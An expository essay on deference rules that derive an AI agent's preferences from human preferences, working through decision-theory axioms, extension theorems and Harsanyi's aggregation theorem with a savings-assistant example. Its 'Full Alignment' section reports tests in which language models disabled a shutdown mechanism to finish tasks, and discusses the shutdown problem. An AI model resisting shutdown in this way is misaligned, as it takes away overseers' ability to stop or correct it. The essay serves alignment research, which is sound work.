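# Deriving an agent's preferences from human preferences through a deference rule

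## What the deference rule says

A deference rule derives an agent's preferences from human preferences. If people prefer one option to another, so does the agent. The agent can be a trustee, a company or a computer program. Economists and philosophers have long studied such rules under several names. Researchers who build artificial agents have taken them up because an agent that wants only what people want should cause them little trouble.

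Suppose a software assistant manages one user's savings and has $10,000 to invest for a year. A government bond will return $10,300 for certain. A share fund will be worth either $13,000 or $9,000, with equal probability. The fund has the higher average, $11,000, but nobody has told the assistant to maximise averages, and it has no preferences of its own about money or risk. It follows only the user's preferences, so if the user prefers the bond, the assistant does too. This rule is harder to apply when the user has no preference or has circular preferences, or when two people share the account.

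### Preference, indifference and gaps

Each of the assistant's options is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. The fund has two possible outcomes, and the bond has one, with probability 1. A rule about preference has to cover lotteries because agents usually choose actions that make outcomes more or less probable, rather than choosing outcomes directly.

X ≻ Y means that someone strictly prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats asymmetry as part of the meaning of strict preference, so someone who prefers X to Y does not also prefer Y to X. There is more disagreement about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think it is a judgement that explains a person's choices. The rival view, popular among economists, is that a preference is just a disposition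 to choose.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley adopts a version of the rival view for artificial agents. On this definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X every time in a choice between the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. This suits the agent's side of a deference rule, since the people who build the agent care about what it does. The human side is harder because a user who judges the bond better may still click on the fund. An assistant that defers to clicks will then do the opposite of one that defers to judgements.

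An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of one option, however small, creates a preference. In an earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley illustrates indifference with two envelopes that hold three dollar bills each. If a bill is added to either envelope, you prefer that one. With a preferential gap, some improvements or worsenings don't create a preference. For example, you may have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, and still have none after the accountant's salary goes up a little.

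A numerical scale cannot represent gaps. Suppose you prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. If equal numbers stood for a lack of preference, pistachio would need the same number as both mint flavours, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint. Some gaps would close if you thought a little longer, but others may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse.

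Common ways of collecting human preferences hide the difference. For example, developers often show people two answers from a language model and require them to pick one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who must choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to the system that learns from the choices, because they may choose one today and the other tomorrow.

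### The axioms of rational choice

Decision theorists usually count an agent as rational if its preferences meet four conditions. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them violates this condition.

Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. For example, a user who prefers the bond to the fund and the fund to a casino chip must prefer the bond to the chip. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X violates transitivity. The full condition also covers indifference, which makes it more demanding. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, a person may be indifferent between each cup and the next, because nobody can taste one grain, and yet prefer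 the first cup to the final one.

A mixture of X and Z is a lottery that yields X with probability α and Z with probability 1−α. If an agent prefers X to Y, independence requires it to prefer the mixture of X and Z to the mixture of Y and Z with the same α, for any Z and any α above zero. For example, a user who prefers the bond to the fund should also prefer a coin toss that gives the bond on heads and cash on tails to one that gives the fund on heads and cash on tails.

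Many people break this condition and see nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The cautious option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The bold option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the cautious option. If both options instead pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to the bold one, even though the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same.

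The last condition, continuity, excludes infinitely large differences in value. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there must be some probability p at which it is indifferent between Y and a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Suppose the user ranks $13,000 above $10,300 and $10,300 above $9,000. If the user would be indifferent between the bond and the fund when the fund has a 60 per cent chance of doing well, then p is 0.6. Some people object that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The encyclopedia answers that these people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

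In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if a utility function represents them. Such a function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The user's answers are enough to construct one. If $9,000 gets the number 0 and $13,000 gets 1, the bond's $10,300 gets 0.6, the probability at which the user was indifferent. The actual fund, with its even chances, has an expected utility of 0.5, so the user prefers the bond. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the bond gets 3.4 and the fund gets 3, so the ranking is the same.

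An agent of this sort is an expected-utility agent. The theorem does not limit what such an agent values. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world can meet all four conditions, so being rational in this sense does not make an agent deferential.

### Three forms of the rule

Write X ≻ₕ Y for "humans prefer X to Y" and X ≻ₐ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y". Three different rules can pass for deference:

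- The one-way rule: for every X and Y, if X ≻ₕ Y, then X ≻ₐ Y.
- The copying rule: for every X and Y, X ≻ₐ Y if and only if X ≻ₕ Y.
- The unanimity rule: for every X and Y, if X ≻ᵢ Y in every comparison i of a stated kind, then X ≻ₐ Y. The comparisons may be the preferences of different people, one person's choices from different sets of options, or choices under different mixtures.

The one-way rule and the copying rule differ only where humans lack a preference, in which case the one-way rule allows the agent a preference of its own and the copying rule does not. If humans have a strict preference over every pair, the two rules coincide, because any additional preference the agent had would contradict a human one.

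That happens in recent work on reward models, the learned functions that score a language model's answers during training. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) define a reward model as capturing human preferences if it scores one answer above another whenever a majority prefers the first. This is the one-way rule with "a majority" in place of "humans", and they present it as the weakest constraint one could impose. But they also assume that no comparison ends in a tie, so in their setting it amounts to the copying rule. They prove that no reward model can meet this constraint when the majority's preferences contain a cycle.

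The unanimity rule has long been studied in voting theory, where it is usually called Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply it to reward models by treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. If every principle favours answer A over answer B, A should get the higher score. This is a weak requirement, but the standard training method can violate it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues (2024) give a case where the best-fitting reward function that is linear in an answer's features goes against a preference that all the voters share. Hollender and Kraiczy find the same failure in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree.

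The failure occurs because training minimises a total penalty over all comparisons. Voters who disagree about most pairs keep the scores from spreading far apart. A comparison between two nearly identical answers then adds so little to the total that the best overall fit can get it wrong, even though all voters agree on it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity holds again for linear functions in an idealised case where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal length. Adopting a deference rule as a goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will obey it.

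The one-way rule and the unanimity rule are easy to confuse in everyday wording. "The agent prefers X to Y if humans prefer it in all comparisons" could mean either. If "all" refers to the pairs of lotteries the rule covers, the sentence states the one-way rule, and the agent prefers whichever lottery humans prefer in any pair. If "all" is part of the condition, the sentence states the unanimity rule, and the agent is required to prefer X only if X beats Y in every comparison of some kind.

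Suppose the user picks the bond when the only options are the bond and the fund, but picks the fund when a still riskier investment is added and makes the fund look moderate. Under the one-way rule, with preference tested by choices between two options, the assistant must prefer the bond. Under the unanimity rule, with every list counted as a comparison, the assistant need not prefer the bond, because the user doesn't pick it every time. As long as the choice between two options is among the comparisons, any agent that obeys the one-way rule also obeys the unanimity rule, but an agent can obey the unanimity rule and break the one-way rule.

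### Uniqueness, consistency and merit

The one-way rule can leave the agent's preferences open where the user has none. Suppose the user's savings will end up at either bank A or bank B, on identical terms, and the user has no preference between the banks or between any lotteries over them. Each lottery can be described by its probability of ending up at A. One expected-utility agent gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, so it prefers an 80 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance. Another reverses these utilities and prefers the 30 per cent chance. A third gives both banks the same utility and is indifferent. All three obey the one-way rule, because the user has no preference that they could violate. The copying rule excludes the first two. If the user instead preferred a higher chance of A to a lower one, only the first agent would obey the one-way rule.

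Whether a rational agent can obey the rule is a separate question. In the two-banks case, many different rational agents can, so the rule doesn't single one out. If the user prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the one-way rule settles every pair, but no agent with transitive preferences can obey it. Similarly, an agent that adopts both of the user's preferences in Allais's example violates independence. In the ice-cream case, where the user's preferences have a gap, a rational agent can obey the one-way rule by placing pistachio anywhere on its scale, as long as mint with chips stays above mint. Under the copying rule, the same gap makes the agent's preferences incomplete. A family of extension theorems that begins in the 1930s gives the general test for when a rational agent can obey the one-way rule. Finding out how often human preferences are cyclic requires experiments.

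A deference rule could be consistent with every axiom, give a unique result, and still be bad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong basis for the rule, because people construct them from reasons and values, and they change with time and context. It proposes aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy people's expressed preferences by changing what they want. An agent that defers to observed preferences also adopts people's mistakes; *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives intransitive preferences as an example.

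A defender can answer the last objection, and part of the first, by deferring only to the preferences people would have after reflection. But the defender then needs a theory of which reflections count, and no deference rule provides one. These objections don't affect whether the agent's derived preferences are unique or consistent, which depends only on the structure of the human preferences used as input.

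### Full Alignment

The strongest practical reason for a deference rule is that agents may resist being switched off. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to their shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks.

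Thornley calls the obvious remedy, an agent that always does what humans want, Full Alignment. Such an agent would shut down whenever they wanted it to, without a special clause about shutdown buttons. This follows from the one-way rule, because if the user prefers the assistant off to the assistant running, then the assistant prefers to be off, and on the behavioural definition of preference it will reliably choose to be off.

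Thornley thinks Full Alignment is a good target but that developers may well miss it. They may reward the wrong behaviour. Even if they reward the right behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. It may also start to work against its developers partway through training. He attributes much of this difficulty to the complexity of human preferences, all of which a fully aligned agent would have to track. Transitivity, by comparison, takes one sentence to state, and he expects conditions that simple to be much easier to train. He proposes an agent designed to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, whatever else differs between them, so that it will not give anything up to change when it is shut down.

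Full Alignment also requires more than the one-way rule. A user who has never thought about whether the assistant should keep running overnight may have no preference either way. The one-way rule permits an assistant that prefers to keep running in this case, just as it permits one with a favourite bank. The copying rule forbids that preference, but an assistant that copied the user's lack of preference would, by Thornley's definition, shut down on some nights and keep running on others.

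## When a rational agent can obey the rule: the extension theorems

Under the copying rule, the agent satisfies exactly the axioms that the human does, so a rational agent can obey the rule only if the human is rational too.

A user whose preferences have gaps passes on the gaps and also a less obvious fault. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) builds on a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971. He showed that preferences over a set of options that doesn't fall into separate pieces must be complete if they are transitive, continuous, and include at least one strict preference. Continuity here differs slightly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's version. It requires that a small enough change in a lottery never overturn a strict preference, and that "at least as good as" still hold when lotteries converge to a limit. The lotteries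 over a fixed list of outcomes form a set in one piece, because small adjustments of the probabilities lead from any lottery to any other. A user with gaps in their preferences over these lotteries must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's three conditions.

So a transitive user with gaps must have a discontinuity somewhere, and the assistant copies it. Suppose the user judges investments by average return and chance of a loss, and prefers one to another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Of two funds with the same chance of a loss, the user prefers the one with the higher return, but this preference disappears if that fund's chance of a loss rises by one in a billion.

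### Extending human preferences to a ranking

The one-way rule lets the agent add preferences of its own. A rational agent can therefore obey it if the human preferences have a rational extension, which is a fuller set of preferences that keeps all the original ones. In the easiest case, the agent's preferences only have to be complete and transitive, so that it can rank all its options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

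Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, settled the main question by proving that any transitive strict preference relation has an extension that is transitive and complete. The idea is to fill the gaps one at a time. In the ice-cream example, the user prefers mint with chips to plain mint but cannot place pistachio. We can put pistachio above plain mint. To keep the preferences transitive, we must also put everything the user ranks above pistachio over everything the user ranks below plain mint. This could only cause a contradiction if the user already preferred plain mint to pistachio, which they don't. We then repeat the step until no gaps remain.

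The procedure ends if the number of options is finite. If it is infinite, the theorem still guarantees that a complete ranking exists, but *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) points out that the theorem is not constructive. A developer who relies on it therefore knows that an obedient agent is possible, but not how to build one.

Szpilrajn assumed transitive preferences, which is more than the agent needs. Suppose the user prefers the bond to the fund and the fund to a casino chip, but has never compared the bond with the chip. These preferences aren't transitive, because transitivity would require the user to prefer the bond to the chip. An assistant can still rank the bond first, the fund second and the chip third.

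In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition. Someone weakly prefers X to Y if they prefer X or are indifferent between the two. *Suzumura Consistency* (Bossert, 2008) states the theorem that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if no chain of weak preferences that contains a strict one returns to its start. If there is such a chain, no ranking can keep all the preferences in it. If there isn't, the agent can add every preference that the chains imply, such as the bond over the chip, and then fill the remaining gaps as Szpilrajn did.

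Suzumura's extensions keep both indifference and strict preference. The one-way rule is easier to obey because it only requires the agent to keep strict preferences. In the example of the thousand cups of coffee, the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last. These attitudes form a cycle of weak preferences, one of them strict, so no ranking can keep them all. But an agent can obey the one-way rule by preferring each cup slightly to the next, which breaks the drinker's ties and keeps the strict preference. A ranking agent can't obey the one-way rule only when there is a cycle made up entirely of strict preferences.

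If the user's strict preferences contain even one cycle, no transitive agent can obey the one-way rule. Suppose the user prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The rule requires the agent to have all three preferences. By transitivity, the first two imply that the agent prefers X to Z. But it also prefers Z to X, and nobody can strictly prefer each of two things to the other. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction through repeated use of transitivity. The argument doesn't rely on completeness, so it also applies to agents whose preferences have gaps, and it holds however orderly the user's other preferences are.

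Bossert connects Suzumura's condition to money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent with less than it could have kept. An agent that holds X and has the cyclic preferences above will swap X for Z, swap Z for Y, and then pay a fee to get X back. If an agent's preferences satisfy the condition, no series of trades it finds acceptable ends in such a loss.

When the assistant sees only what the user picks from lists of options, the same idea applies to choices. A choice reveals X to be at least as good as Y if the user picks X from a list that also contains Y. Bossert describes a theorem by Marcel Richter, according to which a ranking can explain all the choices if and only if they meet one condition. If the choices reveal an option to be at least as good as every other option on a list, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, the user must pick it from that list, perhaps along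 with others that tie with it. A user violates this condition by picking the bond over the fund when they are the only options, but picking the fund when a still riskier investment joins the list. The choice from the longer list reveals the fund to be at least as good as the bond, so the user should have been willing to pick the fund from the shorter list too. No ranking explains both choices, and an assistant that tests preferences only by choices between two options would not detect the inconsistency.

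"Humans" may also refer to several people. Suppose four people share the account, and the assistant counts one investment as preferred to another if three of the four favour it. Two people rank the bond first, the fund second and the chip third. The third person ranks them chip, bond, fund, and the fourth ranks them fund, chip, bond. The bond then beats the fund and the fund beats the chip, each by three to one, but the bond and the chip tie. The group's preferences therefore aren't transitive, but the assistant can still rank the investments bond, fund, chip.

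*A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura 2006) works out which majorities are safe in this way. With k options, supporters must outnumber opponents by more than k − 1 to one, so three to one is enough for three options but not for four. For example, if four people rank four options as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one. When there are at least as many options as people, unanimity is the only safe rule that treats all people alike, treats all options alike, and works for any rankings people hold. There are always more lotteries than people, since even two outcomes give infinitely many lotteries.

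### The test for expected-utility agents

An expected-utility agent must satisfy independence and continuity as well as have a ranking, so it can obey the rule for fewer sets of human preferences. If the set is finite, an exact test shows whether the agent can obey the rule.

We can write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. If the outcomes are $9,000, $10,300 and $13,000, the bond is (0, 1, 0) and the fund is (0.5, 0, 0.5). We can also write a utility function as a list of numbers in the same order, such as u = (0, 0.6, 1). The expected utility of a lottery p is p·u, which we find by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

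The agent prefers p to q if p·u is greater than q·u, which is the same as (p − q)·u being greater than zero, so only the difference p − q matters. If p is the bond and q is the fund, this difference is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), because switching from the fund to the bond moves 0.5 of probability from each extreme outcome to the middle one.

Suppose humans prefer p₁ to q₁, p₂ to q₂, and so on up to pₘ and qₘ. Call the differences d₁ to dₘ. An expected-utility agent can obey the one-way rule only if there is a utility function u for which every dᵢ·u is positive. Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, gives the condition:

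- Such a u exists if and only if there are no weights λ₁, …, λₘ, all non-negative and not all zero, for which λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ = 0.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose some weights make the sum zero. Then for any u, the product of the sum with u, which equals λ₁(d₁·u) + … + λₘ(dₘ·u), is also zero. If u respected every preference, each dᵢ·u would be positive and so would the total, so no u can respect every preference.

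Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) proves the other direction by constructing a utility function. The differences can be treated as points in space, and their weighted averages form a shape. If no weights make the sum zero, the origin lies outside this shape. Let c be the point of the shape nearest to the origin. The point c + t(dᵢ − c), which is a fraction t of the way from c to any dᵢ, is also in the shape, so its squared length is at least that of c. Expanding the square, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives dᵢ·c ≥ c·c, which is positive. This holds for every dᵢ, so c is a utility function that respects all the preferences.

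The weights can be scaled to add up to 1 and used as the probabilities of drawing each of the m pairs. Suppose one ticket gives the preferred lottery from the drawn pair, and a second ticket gives the rejected one. If the weighted differences sum to zero, the two tickets give every outcome the same probability, so they are the same lottery. But an agent that satisfies independence must prefer the second ticket more each time a rejected lottery in it is replaced by the preferred lottery from the same pair. Making all the replacements turns the second ticket into the first, so by transitivity the agent must prefer a lottery to itself.

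This argument uses only transitivity and independence. So if human preferences fail the test, no agent that satisfies both axioms can obey the rule, even one with incomplete or discontinuous preferences. For a finite list of preferences, relaxing completeness or continuity therefore doesn't make the rule possible to obey in any more cases.

Cycles always fail the test. Suppose X, Y and Z are certain outcomes, written (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the user prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The differences are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which sum to zero with equal weights. The same happens in a cycle of any length, with any lotteries, because each lottery is added once and subtracted once.

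A computer can run the test on a long list of preferences, since it only has to decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Fishburn recommends much the same procedure for checking whether a person's preferences fit a simpler kind of utility function. If the agent must also preserve indifference, the test can include each indifferent pair as a difference whose weight may be positive or negative.

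### Allais's choices

Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle, as Allais's example shows. Many people prefer the cautious option in the original choice, and many of them prefer the bold option when the choice is changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option.

| Option | $0 | $2,400 | $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold, original | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
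| Cautious, changed | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Bold, changed | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The original preference has the difference (−0.01, 0.34, −0.33), and the changed one has (0.01, −0.34, 0.33). With equal weights these sum to zero, so no expected-utility agent can have both preferences. The original choice requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the changed choice requires the reverse.

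The conflict is easier to see if a coin toss decides whether someone faces the original choice or the changed one. If they get their preferred option whichever choice they face, they end up with $0 with probability 0.335, $2,400 with probability 0.5 and $2,500 with probability 0.165. If they get the option they rejected instead, the probabilities are the same.

The four lotteries are all different, and the preferences between them form no cycle. A transitive agent can obey both preferences, for example by ranking the original cautious option first, followed by the original bold, changed bold and changed cautious options. Even if the human's preferences contain no cycles, there may be no expected-utility agent that can obey them.

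Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, a review of the theory's history, accepts that reasonable people often violate its assumptions, so Allais's choices may not be a mistake for the agent to correct. A developer whose users make these choices has to give up one of the two preferences, give up independence, or weaken the rule so that the agent need not adopt either preference.

### Infinitely many lotteries

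A deference rule covers every pair of lotteries, so the list of human preferences may be infinite, in which case Gordan's theorem doesn't apply. Fishburn's proof requires a finite list to ensure that the shape contains its boundary. If it doesn't, its points may get arbitrarily close to the origin without reaching it.

This can happen with someone who thinks no risk of death is worth taking for $10. Suppose this person prefers gaining $10 to gaining nothing and, for every whole number n, prefers gaining nothing to a lottery that brings death with probability 1/n and $10 otherwise. Let gaining nothing have utility 0 and gaining $10 have utility 1. If n only goes up to a million, a utility of minus one million for death fits all these preferences. But for any finite utility of death, a large enough n makes the gamble worth taking. So no utility function fits the whole list, even though every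 finite part of it passes the test.

The weights show the same thing. The difference for $10 over nothing plus the difference for nothing over the gamble equals the difference between $10 and death, divided by n. This sum shrinks towards zero as n grows but never reaches it. A condition like continuity has to exclude such cases.

The economist Robert Aumann found conditions that do. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for people who cannot compare every pair of options. Fishburn's 1970 book adapts the main result to strict preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the person's preferences over lotteries meet three conditions:

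- They are transitive.
- They satisfy independence and its converse: if the person prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z, they prefer X to Y.
- They don't reverse at a limit. If the person prefers a mixture of X and V to a mixture of Y and W for every positive share of X and Y, however small, they don't prefer W to V.

Then there is a utility function u such that whenever the person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. Someone who would accept no risk of death to gain $10 breaks the last condition. They prefer getting nothing to any gamble that offers $10 with some chance of death, but once the chance is zero they prefer the $10.

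Aumann's utility function describes the same person whose preferences he started from. If a separate agent has that function instead, his theorem becomes a result about the one-way rule. The theorem doesn't require complete preferences, so when human preferences meet its conditions, an expected-utility agent can obey the rule even if those preferences have gaps.

The mathematics is harder with infinitely many outcomes, and Aumann's 1962 paper discusses the difficulties. Aumann's 1964 correction, also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reports that one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the condition on limits is stronger. The Hebrew University's record of the 1962 paper lists another corrigendum, from 2019.

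Fishburn (1972), in *Alternative Axiomatizations of One-Way Expected Utility*, removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes by strengthening the condition on limits. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, extended the result to more general lotteries, including those that spread probability over infinitely many outcomes. "One-way expected utility" is Fishburn's name for a utility function that ranks one lottery above another whenever the person prefers it, but may also do so when the person has no preference between them. Human preferences need not be transitive for such a function to exist, but they must have no cycles.

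A developer could also keep the person's absolute priority for safety and give up continuity in the agent. Herzberg (2009) proves in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* that some preferences that are only partly continuous have a utility function on a scale with infinitely large differences. On such a scale, death can be infinitely worse than losing $10. The proof relies on Aumann's theorem when the preferences are also incomplete.

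### Many agents can pass the same test

Human preferences that pass the test are usually compatible with more than one agent. Suppose the assistant knows only that the user prefers the bond to the fund. Fishburn's construction then gives the utility function (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which is the bond's probabilities minus the fund's. An agent with this function prefers the bond to the fund, but it is also indifferent between $9,000 and $13,000 and prefers $10,300 to both. It still obeys every preference on the list, because the list doesn't include a preference for more money.

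Adding that preference narrows the possible utilities but doesn't settle what the agent will choose. If the utility of $9,000 is 0 and that of $13,000 is 1, the utility of $10,300 can now be any number above 0.5 and below 1. An agent that sets it at 0.55 will take a fund with a 90 per cent chance of $13,000 over the bond, while one that sets it at 0.95 will take the bond. Both agents obey all the user's stated preferences.

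If there are at least three outcomes, any finite list of strict preferences that passes the test fits more than one rational agent. Each preference only requires one expected utility to exceed another, so you can change the utility of any outcome slightly without reversing any preference on the list. Some of these changes give an agent that ranks other lotteries differently.

Agents that only need a ranking have even more freedom. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives from Suzumura's theorem that if a person's preferences are transitive and don't rank X against Y, they have a complete, transitive extension that puts X above Y and another that puts Y above X. Expected-utility agents don't always have this choice. Suppose a user has stated a preference only for the cautious option in Allais's original choice. The cautious option differs from the bold one in the same way before and after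 the change, so every expected-utility agent that obeys the rule must also choose the cautious option after the change, even though the user might well have chosen the bold one if asked.

Enough human preferences can determine the agent's preferences completely. Suppose the user is an expected-utility agent who is indifferent between the bond and the fund when the fund has a 60 per cent chance of doing well. The user then prefers the bond at 59.9 per cent and the fund at 60.1 per cent. An obedient agent must therefore give $10,300 a utility between 0.599 and 0.601, and comparisons ever closer to 60 per cent rule out every value except 0.6. The one-way rule doesn't itself require the agent to copy the user's indifference, but the user's strict preferences on either side force it to. More generally, if a user satisfies all the axioms and isn't indifferent between everything, only one expected-utility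 agent can obey that user, apart from the choice of zero point and unit for utility.

If the user's preferences have a gap, they no longer determine an exact utility. Suppose the user prefers the bond when the fund's chance of doing well is below 50 per cent, prefers the fund when it is above 70 per cent, and has no preference in between. The utility of $10,300 can then be any number from 0.5 to 0.7. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) represents such a person by a set of utility functions, but an expected-utility agent has only one. If the fund has a 60 per cent chance of doing well, an agent that sets the utility at 0.5 will buy the fund and an agent that sets it at 0.7 will buy the bond, and the user's preferences give no reason to build one rather than the other.

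## Unanimity among people: Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

When several people have a stake in the savings, "humans prefer the bond" can mean that they all do. The deference rule then becomes a unanimity rule, under which the agent prefers X to Y if everyone does. When no individual's preferences form a cycle, a majority's still can, but unanimous preferences can't, because everyone would have to share the cycle. If at least one person is an expected-utility agent, another expected-utility agent can always obey the rule by copying that person's preferences.

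Copying one person is hardly deference to the group. In a 1955 paper, the economist John Harsanyi proved that the alternatives are all compromises of one mathematical kind. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, economists took some time to see that this paper and his 1953 paper had given their field a new direction.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem needs four assumptions:

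- Each person is an expected-utility agent.
- The agent that acts for them is one too.
- They all agree on the probabilities.
- The agent obeys the unanimity rule, and there is at least one pair of lotteries on which everyone has the same strict preference.

It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, u = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with no negative weights. The sum may also include a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

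*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) states the theorem with a slightly different condition, that the agent is indifferent whenever everyone is. The unanimity rule implies this condition. Suppose everyone is indifferent between P and Q, but the agent prefers P. Take R and S such that everyone prefers R to S. Mix a small amount of S into P, and the same amount of R into Q. Everyone prefers the second mixture, because they prefer R to S and are indifferent between P and Q. But if the amount is small enough, the agent still prefers the first mixture, which violates the unanimity rule.

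So the agent's expected utility for a lottery can depend only on the people's expected utilities for it. An equal mixture of two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and it gives the agent the average of its own. The same holds for unequal mixtures. Only a linear function preserves averages, so the agent's expected utility must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities. If one person's weight were negative, the agent would oppose a change that gave that person a large gain and everyone else a tiny one, even though everyone would want it.

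If two people have exactly opposite preferences, they never agree on which of two lotteries is better, so the unanimity rule places no limits on the agent.

Suppose Ana and Ben share the account. Both give $9,000 a utility of 0 and $13,000 a utility of 1, but Ana gives the bond's $10,300 a utility of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.3. Both prefer the bond when the fund's chance of doing well is below 30 per cent, and both prefer the fund when it is above 60 per cent. Between those chances, Ana prefers the bond and Ben prefers the fund. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the assistant gives $10,300 a utility of 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.3w. With equal weights this is 0.45, so the assistant buys the actual fund, which has an even chance of doing well. If Ana's weight is more than two thirds, the assistant buys the bond. Both sets of weights satisfy the unanimity rule, and Ana's and Ben's preferences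 don't determine which the assistant should use.

Insisting on equal weights doesn't help, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Ben's preferences stay the same if his scale runs from 0 to 10 and he gives the bond 3. But an assistant that adds his utilities on this scale to Ana's will buy the fund whenever its chance of doing well is above 33 per cent, rather than 45 per cent as before. To give equal weights a meaning, someone has to compare how much a gain matters to Ana with how much it matters to Ben. One convention is to make everyone's scale run from 0 to 1 before adding. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a 2021 theorem by Brandl that leads to sums of this kind. The convention gives someone who cares a great deal about the outcomes the same range as someone who hardly cares.

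Harsanyi read the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's welfare. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, recounts Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. If Ana needs better odds than Ben before she will gamble, she may simply be more cautious, and $10,300 may do her no more good than it does him.

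### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies only if everyone agrees on the probability that the fund will do well. But people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them.

Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which would mean his own death. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers it to backing out. The agent must then prefer the duel too, by the unanimity rule.

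An agent that gives both men equal weight cannot prefer the duel. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, so the total is −4 whatever the agent believes about the men's skill. An agent that favours the first man and adopts his beliefs prefers the duel only if it weights his utility more than 41 times as heavily as the other man's.

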